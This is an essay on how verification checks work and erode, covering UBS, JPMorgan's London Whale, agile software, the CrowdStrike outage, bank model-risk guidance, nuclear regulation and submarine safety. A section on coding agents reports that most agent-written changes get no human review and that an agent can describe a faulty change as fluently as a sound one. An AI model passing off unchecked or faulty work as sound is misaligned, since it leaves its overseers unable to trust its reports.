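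UBS's failure to check its risk is puzzling because the bank kept that risk. When New York garages passed dirty cars, other people breathed the exhaust, but UBS's own shareholders bore its losses. The labour would also have been cheap. The CDO desk was responsible for about $12 billion of write-downs in 2007. Forty analysts at $500,000 each, a generous guess, would have cost $20 million a year, or one six-hundredth of that. The larger cost would have come from acting on their work, because an honest valuation would have meant closing a business that had helped the investment bank to record results in 2006.

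The seller of a security pays for its rating, so UBS was also judging the slices it kept from its own CDOs by ratings that its own deals had paid for. The table shows how quickly a super senior can lose its protection when defaults rise together, a weakness that the rating agencies had not accounted for, according to the Swiss regulator.

### Rivals who did their own valuation

Other banks in the same markets did much better. The Senior Supervisors Group compared 11 firms that were all significant competitors in those markets, and their results up to the end of 2007 ranged from very large losses to no serious surprises.

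The firms that did well had distrusted the ratings before the trouble started. They employed specialists to analyse the underlying mortgages and value the securities independently. The few that used their own valuation models for subprime super seniors before the third quarter of 2007 could sell or hedge in time, and they generally avoided large unexpected write-downs on them. Some had identified the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to act while hedges were still affordable.

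Once prices became uncertain, some of these firms ordered a trading desk to sell part of a holding to see what it would fetch. The firm took a loss on the part it sold but learned something about the value of the rest. Other firms watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral, since a partner who rejected a price had probably seen a lower one elsewhere.

The firms that lost the most kept pricing super seniors at or near face value while the underlying mortgages visibly deteriorated. The supervisors remarked that several of these firms had sophisticated methods for judging credit in other parts of the business but did not apply them to super seniors.

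At the firms that did well, risk managers had authority and dealt constantly with senior business managers, while at the others they had less to do with the people taking the risks. Formal independence did not separate the two groups, since it did not come up as a problem at any of the firms visited. At some firms, risk managers could not get senior managers to take severe stress scenarios seriously because the scenarios seemed too extreme. Independence is only part of the definition of effective challenge, which also requires reviewers to have influence.

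Competition still made it harder for banks to be cautious, but it did not determine whether they were. Firms with large unexpected losses had typically been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading position, and some had grown faster than their controls. But some rivals with the same customers in the same boom chose not to stockpile assets for CDOs because they thought the risk outweighed the return. Credit Suisse, UBS's local rival, fared much better under the same regulator, though it too reported a loss in the first quarter of 2008.

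The comparison suggests that independent valuation made the difference but cannot prove it. The supervisors interviewed managers in November 2007, when everyone already knew which firms had lost money, and it is easy to find good practice at a firm with good results. The sample was small, and the supervisors called their work an interim assessment because the turmoil had not ended. A bank could also have escaped the losses by luck, or because it had never been strong in CDOs. The valuation finding is more convincing than most, though, because a mechanism explains it. Firms that knew their slices were falling in value had a reason to act that firms carrying them at full price lacked.

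### The London Whale

In October 2009, a follow-up report by the same group concluded that banks had made progress but still needed to do substantial work on governance, incentives and internal controls, according to *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009), a notice from the OCC, a US bank regulator. These practices were tested in 2012 at JPMorgan, which had weathered the crisis better than most banks.

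JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. The bank lost about $6 billion on the positions.

In January 2012 the office was over its limit on VaR. At the end of the month the bank's reviewers hastily approved a new VaR model for it, and the office's reported VaR fell by about half, which brought it back under the limit without reducing its trades. Staff ran the model by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, so prices looked steadier than they were. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million,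 up from the $67 million it had reported in April.

JPMorgan did have a review process, whereas at UBS nobody had seriously questioned how the system treated super seniors. One of JPMorgan's limits had also worked, showing that the position was too big. The bank responded badly, changing the measurement because that was quicker than cutting the trades. A validator who had asked why the office needed a new model that month would have had good grounds to delay approving it.

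CFO reported that the bank's own task force found some of the reasons nobody insisted. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, and its risk committee met infrequently. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the position.

One loss is weak evidence of how well banks in general had learned to check their models, because outsiders seldom hear about the bad models that reviewers reject. But JPMorgan's case shows that, less than four years after the crisis, a large bank with validators, limits and a risk committee could still approve a faulty model when its traders most needed a lower risk estimate.

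## Dropping written specifications: commercial software after 2000

JPMorgan kept its review process and still approved a faulty model. In contrast, many commercial software firms after 2000 openly stopped writing specifications, a costly check, and argued that they were better off without them. They may have been right, since a fault on a web page usually does little harm, is noticed quickly and is easy to undo.

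### What the US military required

The Department of Defense's *DOD-STD-2167A*, issued in 1988, is an example of the heavy process. A contractor wrote down what the software had to do, then how it would work, before building and testing it. The standard lists 18 kinds of document, from requirements specifications to operators' manuals, and provides for six formal reviews and two audits. Officials could delete requirements that did not suit a particular contract.

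Suppose the valve factory sells software that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipeline passes a limit. Under the standard, developers would link the written requirement to the part of the design that met it and to the test that checked it. The people who wrote the software could not run the final tests, and the testers needed enough authority to get faults corrected. The design document also had a section for anything essential to understanding the design, which could include the reasons for it.

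Some of the Pentagon's own advisers disliked this approach. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), chaired by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, reviewed a draft of the standard and blamed its "document-driven, specify-then-build approach" for many of the military's software problems. The task force argued that deciding what the software should do was the hardest part of the work, and that users needed to try a prototype before anyone settled the requirements. It still wanted a specification, but one written after the prototype. The Department of Defense later replaced the standard with *MIL-STD-498* (1994).

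### Why commercial developers wrote less down

Military standards did not bind commercial firms, but many firms had document-heavy processes of their own. In February 2001, 17 software developers met at a ski resort in Utah to discuss alternatives. In *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, Beck, Beedle and colleagues (2001) wrote that they valued "working software over comprehensive documentation", though they saw value in both. *Agile* teams work in short cycles, show customers working software at the end of each, and expect the requirements to change.

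Fowler and Highsmith (2001) argued in *The Agile Manifesto* that customers care whether the software works, not whether its documents are complete. Finished documents are also a poor sign of progress, because a team may deliver its requirements and design on time and discover only during testing that the project is failing. Both men had signed the manifesto and were tired of hearing that agile teams lacked documentation. They replied that "the issue is understanding", which they thought people usually gained faster by talking than by reading.

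Commercial pressure also played a part. Ken Schwaber, another signatory, had sold tools that automated heavy methods. When asked which of those methods his own company used, he said none, because any of them would have put it out of business. Highsmith's *History* (2001), an account of the meeting, argues that companies had to get rid of make-work to succeed in e-commerce. But these firms' customers could judge the product every few weeks, so competition was much less likely to degrade the quality they could see.

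### What took the place of the documents

The internet let firms shorten the cycle further. Under *continuous deployment*, developers release each small change as soon as it passes its tests. Etsy, an online marketplace, reported more than 11,000 releases in 2011. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes the practice at Facebook and at OANDA, a currency-trading firm with about 80 developers. Neither company had a separate testing team. Developers tested their own work, decided when to release it, and were on call if it failed, so they quickly felt the effects of their mistakes.

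The table pairs the old requirements with the practices that took over most of their work. The match is only rough.

| Old requirement | Substitute | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements, each linked to a test | Automated tests that run on every change | Whether the software still does what its developers thought to test | Cases nobody thought of, and misunderstandings of what users need |
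| Design documents and formal design reviews | Code review, in which another developer reads the change | Visible mistakes, and whether a colleague can follow the change | Interactions with code outside the change |
| Final tests by independent staff | Staged release, first to employees or a few users | Behaviour in real use | Rare faults and slow harm |
| Test reports and audits | Monitoring of the live system | Crashes, delays and other things instruments measure | Wrong results that look normal |
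| Formal approval of changes | Rollback, which restores the previous version | Nothing, but it shortens the harm | Damage that outlasts the faulty version |

Staged release works best against common faults. If a firm with a million users first sends a change to 1 per cent of them, a fault that affects one user in 1,000 will hit about ten people in that group. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has a 90 per cent chance of affecting nobody in the group. It will then affect about ten people after the full release, which hardly matters if a photograph fails to load but could matter a great deal if a medical device gives the wrong dose.

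For ordinary web software, releasing a change to a few users and withdrawing it quickly if it fails is often cheaper than writing a specification and reviewing it formally. Suppose a specification and review costing $50,000 would prevent a fault that costs each affected user $1 an hour. If the firm sends the change to 1 per cent of its million users and withdraws it within an hour, the fault costs $10,000, so skipping the review saves money even before counting the delay it would cause. The same fault would cost $24 million if the firm sent the change to everyone and needed a day to undo it.

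The substitutes for written specifications can erode too. OANDA once lost a significant amount of money within seconds because of a bug that its automated tests had caught. Developers had ignored the failing tests because so many earlier alarms were false. Senior managers wanted to add a testing team and more layers of approval, but the engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and use the results in every release decision.

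### What the two companies measured

Savor and colleagues studied Facebook from 2008 to 2014, when its development staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold. The amount of code each developer released per week stayed roughly constant. Employees logged failures in a database and graded them by severity. For every extra 10,000 releases a month, the trend lines show about four more critical failures, 13 more medium-priority failures and 61 more minor ones.

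Facebook's record also shows a trade-off between speed and quality. Output surged from about January 2009 to July 2010, and so did urgent fixes. Efforts to improve quality then reduced output somewhat. The company could change course because it was counting its failures and they appeared quickly, unlike the cracked valves that take years to leak.

The study has no comparison group, and several of its authors worked for the two companies. Its failure count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. OANDA kept no failure database, so the researchers assumed a critical failure whenever developers released the same software again within 48 hours. Both companies also invested heavily in the substitutes, with 5 per cent of Facebook's engineers and 15 per cent of OANDA's building release tools. A firm that dropped its documents without that investment might do much worse.

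OANDA also provided something closer to a controlled comparison, because it supplied its trading software to several large banks whose policies did not allow continuous updates. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers went unfixed for months. Each release combined thousands of changes, which made failures harder to trace, and the developers who had to fix them had long since moved on to newer versions. The heavier process made each release riskier in this respect, although the comparison is based on the authors' experience and includes no failure rates.

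Surveys of agile projects cover more firms, but they measure project success. *Does Agile work?*, a summary from the project managers' association APM, reports that a study by Serrador and Pinto found agile methods appear to contribute to a more successful end product. *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* (Jørgensen, 2018) scored 122 Norwegian projects on client benefits, cost control and time control. A project could do well on all three even if nobody could explain its software five years later.

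### Finding faults and keeping reasons

All the substitutes in the table find faults or limit the damage they cause, but none is meant to preserve the reasons for a design. Suppose the factory's software waits two seconds before closing the valve, because starting a compressor causes a brief, harmless jump in pressure. A new developer sees a safety device that seems needlessly slow and removes the wait. If no test imitates a compressor starting, the tests still pass, and the valve begins to shut off customers' gas several times a day. A sentence in the design document explaining the wait would have prevented this if the developer had read it.

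Under the military standard, the design section could include such reasons, but nothing guaranteed that contractors would write useful ones or keep them up to date. Release systems at companies like Facebook now link each change to its author, test results and review comments, so a patient developer may be able to work out why the wait is there.

Agile teams otherwise rely on people to remember. Fowler and Highsmith quote a management writer who thought that unwritten knowledge spreads when the people who have it are moved. OANDA typically put new developers on its release team for several months, and both companies trained newcomers for six to 12 weeks. These firms still spend time making their work legible, but they do it through training and conversation instead of documents.

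The arrangement evidently worked well enough for Facebook's developers to keep changing a code base that had grown 50-fold. It works less well when many experienced people leave at once, and it does little for outsiders such as regulators and accident investigators, who were not part of conversations that happened years earlier. A firm could not tell how much of the reasoning it had lost from its output per developer or its number of failures.

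### Where mistakes are hard to undo

Aviation kept its written specifications. A manufacturer cannot test new flight controls by releasing them to 1 per cent of passengers and withdrawing them if a plane crashes. DO-178C, the guidance the FAA accepts for airliner software, requires more work where a failure could cause more harm. For the most critical software, a maker must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. People other than the author must check much of the work.

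Traceability shows whether software meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements are safe. On the 737 MAX, MCAS pushed the nose down as Boeing had designed it to. Even if every requirement had been correctly linked to code and tests, the system would still have relied on one sensor.

The security company CrowdStrike had a staged release process but did not use it for every update. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 hospital services affected, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring.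 The researchers scanned systems from the internet, so they could tell which services had stopped responding but not whether patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for attacks. The company released new versions first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a separate route for the data files the program uses to recognize new attacks. To keep up with attackers, the company sent these files out quickly, without a staged rollout. It regarded them as configuration data rather than code, but a bad file could still crash the machine. Facebook also had trouble with configuration changes, partly because they affected several teams that did not consult one another.

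CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which specified 21 inputs for one type of detection, and the program, which supplied only 20. Earlier tests and files had accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to look for it. The new file required a particular value, and the program crashed the computer when it tried to read the missing input.

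CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because it compared the file with the written specification, which was wrong, and not with the running program. The company also took confidence from a stress test in March and four earlier files that had caused no trouble, much as NASA took confidence from each shuttle that returned safely.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair the crashed ones by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, the crashes would have appeared almost at once, on only about 85,000 machines. Running the file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the fault. The company has since added staged release for these files and lets customers choose when to receive them.

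### Code that no person wrote

Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit changes themselves, put the most strain on code review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent were reviewed only by other agents, and 16 per cent had a recorded review by a person. The true share reviewed by people is probably higher, since some may have read changes without commenting. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that people who do take part are often steering the agent rather than checking its code independently.

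Reviewing this code can also take more work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. If agents wrote all of a team's changes and produced twice as many, reviewers would face about 2.2 times as many rounds. Automated reviewers may relieve some of this load, but developers adopted only 16.6 per cent of their suggestions, against 56.5 per cent of those from people. The AI suggestions they adopted also added more size and complexity to the code than the human ones, leaving more for the next reviewer to understand.

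According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility for the result. How an agent describes its change is also associated with how much attention reviewers give the change and whether the project accepts it. A clear description helps a reviewer, but an agent can describe a faulty change just as fluently as a sound one.

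Agents have also given developers a reason to write specifications again. Many now write files for an agent to read before it starts, describing what the program should do, which conventions to follow and how to test it. Agile teams could rely on colleagues to remember a conversation, but an agent starting a new task often has access only to what somebody has written down. Developers also have more reason to keep these files current than they had with the old design documents, because an outdated instruction soon leads to the wrong code.

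An instruction does not have to include a reason, however. "Wait two seconds before closing the valve" is all an agent needs to write the code. One more sentence, explaining that compressors cause brief jumps in pressure, would let the next developer or agent judge whether the wait is still necessary. Someone who understands the pipeline also has to read the file. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat a single misunderstanding in all three, and they will match one another just as CrowdStrike's file matched its definition.

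## How verification rules weaken as disasters recede

Over decades, regulators and whole professions can make the same mistake as a developer who deletes a safety delay because nobody recorded the reason for it. A disaster shows people why they need a check, and they pay for one. If the check works, years pass without an accident, and people no longer see evidence that they need it. Staff who remember the disaster retire or change jobs, while the cost of the check appears in every budget. NASA undid part of its *Challenger* reforms after ten years, and Boeing regained its authority to certify new jets 30 months after the door plug accident.

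### How long a rule lasts

Suppose one of the imaginary factory's valves bursts and does $100 million of damage. The factory starts a test that costs $1 million a year, which is worth paying if the test removes at least a 1 per cent yearly chance of another burst. In fact it removes about 3 per cent. Just after the burst, the managers put the figure at 10 per cent, but their estimate then shrinks by a fixed share *d* in each quiet year. After *t* years the risk they remember is

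*m*(*t*) = 10% × (1 − *d*)ᵗ

They stop the test when *m* falls below 1 per cent, which takes ln(10) / −ln(1 − *d*) years, or 22 years if *d* is 10 per cent. Staff turnover alone could produce that rate. If a factory replaces a tenth of its staff every year, only about a tenth of the people who were there for the burst remain after 22 years.

| Remembered risk lost each year | Years the test lasts | If the burst frightened managers twice as much | If a new rival doubles the cost of testing |
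|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 58 | 31 |
| 10% | 22 | 28 | 15 |
| 20% | 10 | 13 | 7 |

In every case the managers drop a test that saves at least one and a half times what it costs. A worse disaster makes the rule last surprisingly little longer, while halving the rate of forgetting makes it last twice as long.

The managers can learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether they still need the test, although it is the argument they will hear most often for stopping it. Suppose the test cuts the yearly chance of a burst from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The factory then has a 98 per cent chance of going 22 years without one. If the danger had vanished for some other reason, that chance would be 100 per cent, which is barely different. Whoever stops the test will probably look right, too, because even at a 3 per cent yearly risk the factory has a 74 per cent chance of getting through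 the next ten years without a burst.

Nobody has measured *d* for a real rule, and support can fall suddenly when a new chief executive or government takes over. The model is therefore better for comparing influences on a rule than for predicting when the rule will end.

### Drug companies and bridges

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a similar theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new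 clinical trials, but this caution faded over time. The researchers list staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, tension with investors and long periods without errors among the causes.

Patents and articles are indirect measures of what a company pays attention to. Some of the decline may have occurred because companies had finished investigating a dangerous drug and had good reason to do less testing. Eight years is also too short to observe forgetting that takes a generation.

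In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 accidents. They noticed that major failures of established types of bridge had occurred roughly 30 years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two box-girder bridges, in Wales and Australia, in 1970.

The Tacoma Narrows collapse shows how a precaution can disappear because it works. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind had destroyed earlier suspension bridges, so he stiffened his with trusses and diagonal cables. According to Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, this worked so well that by the 1900s designers probably did not think about wind-induced motion. They gradually left out the stiffening to make bridges slimmer. Each foot of deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than a fifth as much as on the George Washington Bridge. Other suspension bridges had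 already begun to move in the wind, which should have been a warning. The bridge fell in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, though its designer had followed then-accepted practice. Engineers gave its replacement stiffening trusses.

Sibly and Walker argued that engineers forgot why a design method worked and where it stopped working, and kept extending it until it failed. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations.

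The timing is much less convincing than the explanation. Four intervals picked out of 143 accidents could easily look regular by chance, and Sibly and Walker offered the pattern only as a point for discussion. Henry Petroski, an engineer who writes about failure, extended it to predict a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. His prediction was so flexible that it is hard to prove wrong. No cable-stayed bridge fell then, but in American Scientist (2004) he instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that closed soon after opening because they swayed under walkers. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", although Brady reports that Petroski excluded the collapse because the cause was undersized steel plates.

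### The 2018 bank law and Silicon Valley Bank

More recently, Congress loosened rules it had written after the 2008 banking crisis. In 2010 it put all bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter standards, including stress tests. In May 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed many of the requirements for those banks in 2019. Supporters of the higher threshold argued that the failure of a mid-sized bank would not endanger the financial system. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate to raise it.

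Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two days after that, the government guaranteed all its deposits on the grounds that the failure threatened the financial system.

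The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first. When the bank's model showed in 2022 that rising interest rates had pushed it past its risk limits, they changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds the bank held. JPMorgan had done much the same in 2012. But the review also found that supervisors had been slow to act on problems they saw. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing them. Under the rules in force before the 2019 changes, the bank would have faced tougher liquidity requirements and earlier stress tests.

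The review concluded that stricter rules would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank more resilient, but did not claim they would have saved it. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter rules and had taken office after the Federal Reserve relaxed them, so he was judging his predecessors. Most banks under the same lighter rules survived. Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed because most of its deposits were above the insured limit and its customers talked to one another. Relaxing the rules weakened checks that the bank needed, but it was only one of several causes of the failure.

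### Two versions of the same guidance

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should check their models. It expanded on the OCC's 2000 guidance on validation by covering more of a model's life and making effective challenge its guiding principle. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The table compares the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

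| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity"; rigour matters more than organizational structure |
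| Use before validation | If missing data or other limits make validation infeasible, with the gap documented and extra controls | In circumstances such as "an urgent business need", with users informed and suitable controls |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model and other practical constraints warrant |
| Spreadsheets | Home-made ones are "particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in them does not count as a model |
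| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Departure from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Brings no supervisory criticism |

The agencies justified the change by arguing that practices suited to one bank may not suit another with different risks, and that banks should concentrate on the models that matter most. The OCC (2026) described the change as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". A bank with three simple models clearly doesn't need the same system of checks as one with thousands.

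Much of the leniency predates 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told supervisors to take account of a bank's size and complexity. It allowed developers to do some validation if an independent party reviewed it, and said that independence "is not an end in itself". It also permitted temporary exceptions to the usual procedures. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models every year. The promise not to criticize banks for departing from guidance restates a general rule that the agencies adopted in 2021.

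Some evidence also supports the new clause on organizational structure, since formal independence did not separate the banks that did well in 2007 from those that did badly. But an examiner can see from an organization chart whether validators report to the people who built the model, while judging the rigour of a review takes an expert and a lot of time.

The clause on early use is a larger change. In 2011 a bank could use an unvalidated model if something such as a shortage of data made validation infeasible. A bank can now cite business needs, which are strongest when production pressure is high. JPMorgan's traders would surely have called their need for a new risk model urgent in January 2012. The agencies still expect limits or closer monitoring in such cases, but they dropped the 2011 suggestion to set a timeline for finishing the validation. Even the stricter 2011 wording doesn't guarantee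 careful validation, since it was in force when JPMorgan approved that model.

### The exclusion of generative AI

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They took nearly the opposite view of novelty in 2011, when they wrote that extra controls were particularly applicable to new models that a bank could not yet validate. But the old guidance fit chatbots poorly, because it defined a model by its numerical output and its methods depend on a system staying the same long enough for somebody to compare its forecasts with events. The new guidance still covers other kinds of AI, and the agencies told banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever it excludes.

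Opinion in the trade press was divided. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that the change leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models and the new guidance also recognizes the risk of not using models. That second risk is real, since a bank that spends a year validating a better fraud detector loses money to fraud in the meantime.

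Regulators later closed part of the gap. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reported that by the middle of 2026 examiners were asking banks about AI vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework for examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests more human oversight and more independent validation where an AI agent's failure would do more harm. It sensibly ranks a simple agent that can move money as potentially riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. However, it sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

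Regulators can still act under SR 26-2 if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The effect of this power depends on how readily they use it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. Examiners can most easily show that a practice is unsafe after it has caused a loss, but validation is meant to catch problems before then.

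No one yet knows whether any of this has weakened the checks in practice. Large banks employ validators and have their own reasons to keep them, and eight months is too short to see a difference.

### Nuclear oversight since 2025

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which let Davis-Besse postpone its inspection, is also rewriting its rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to finish within 18 months. The order required the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application, and on an existing reactor's continued operation within a year. It also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to remove unnecessary burdens from its reactor inspection programme. The following month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners.

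The order argues that the commission has guarded against remote risks without weighing the harm from building so few reactors. According to the order, 133 reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. It also lists AI among the industries that need the power, so competition in AI is adding to production pressure on the nuclear regulator.

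Some experimental reactors will bypass the commission's licensing and answer to the Department of Energy. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had cut hundreds of pages of security requirements from its orders for these reactors and raised the radiation exposure that triggers an accident investigation. The department had given the new orders to the companies but had not published them.

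The last major accident at an American nuclear plant, Three Mile Island, was in 1979, so few people now working in the industry dealt with it. The industry may have forgotten its lessons, but critics of the old rules could still be right. Slow licensing does harm, including the pollution from power plants that run in place of reactors that were never built.

### Forgetting or pruning

Organizations have to drop some rules, or the rules would accumulate until nobody could follow them all. *Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), a literature review, separates accidental from purposeful forgetting. That distinction is of limited help here, because regulators changed all these rules on purpose. Easterby-Smith and Lyles, in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting*, point out that organizations may forget why they established a routine, and someone can then deliberately abolish it without knowing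 what it was for.

A more useful test is whether the argument for dropping a rule would persuade someone who remembers the disaster well and knows what the rule was meant to prevent. That person expects quiet years, because the rule was supposed to produce them, and will ask for evidence about the danger itself, such as evidence that the product has changed or that a cheaper check catches the same faults. The valve factory's 22 years without a burst would not meet this test, but a record of how many minutes each cracked valve took to leak could, and might justify shortening the test from an hour to 42 minutes.

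The test requires memory rather than fear, so it need not give a veto to people who are still frightened. Rules written just after a disaster are often excessive, but if a rule was excessive from the start, records from that time should show it.

Lighter treatment for small banks with few models does fairly well on this test, since the 2008 losses that prompted SR 11-7 came largely from complex positions at big institutions. The "urgent business need" clause does badly, because anyone who remembers JPMorgan's spreadsheet would want to know what had changed. The fixed deadlines for reactor licences also fail, because the case for them rests on the cost of waiting and includes no evidence about reactors. The question about radiation passes if the commission settles it by examining the health data. An argument can pass and still be mistaken. Supporters of the 2018 law addressed the danger directly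 by claiming that a mid-sized bank could fail without wider harm, but the government rejected that view in 2023.

To apply the test, people need a record of what the old rule caught, and such records are rare. Neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's bulletin on it counts the faulty models that validators stopped in 15 years. If banks had reported even a rough total, the agencies could have seen which kinds of validation were catching errors and which were mostly paperwork. Such a record would also slow forgetting, since people who joined after the crisis could read what validators had found last year. The 2011 guidance contained one such reminder, a warning that validation is important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic, but the agencies left it out in 2026.

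## Verification that lasted: submarine safety and naval reactors

The US Navy adopted a set of slow checks on its submarines in 1963, after one sank, and has kept them through downsizing, an arms race and long shipyard delays. Every year it retells the story of that loss to the people who do the work.

### The loss of *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

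*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the inspections did not delay the boat. They found 14 per cent of those joints substandard. If the uninspected joints were substandard at the same rate, *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

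The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited the electrical systems, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. The crew's last option was to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air pipes and blocked the flow.

### Sixteen losses and one

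The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking. Sullivan testified that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

The Navy counts *Scorpion* separately because it had never certified her under SUBSAFE, so it can say that no certified submarine has sunk. Sullivan added that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented. This second argument is weaker because a later Navy article says the cause is unknown.

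At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines since 1963, but that comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Thirteen of the 16 earlier losses happened before the end of the Second World War. Of the three that followed, *Cochino* sank in 1949 after a battery explosion and *Stickleback* in 1958 after a collision, and SUBSAFE covers neither hazard. If the Navy leaves *Scorpion* out of the count because of what sank her, it should leave these two out as well.

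That leaves one flooding loss in the 18 years before the programme and none in the 63 years since. If such losses had continued at one every 18 years, the chance of having none in 63 years would have been only 3 per cent. The record is still good evidence that submarines became safer, but we can't use it to separate the effect of SUBSAFE from that of better designs and training in the same decades.

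### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE is meant only to ensure that the hull keeps water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. Other Navy organizations deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Engineers draw a boundary around every structure and component that matters for flooding and recovery, and the strict rules apply only inside it. The Navy has redrawn the boundary as recovery equipment improved, and has dropped some rules as a result.

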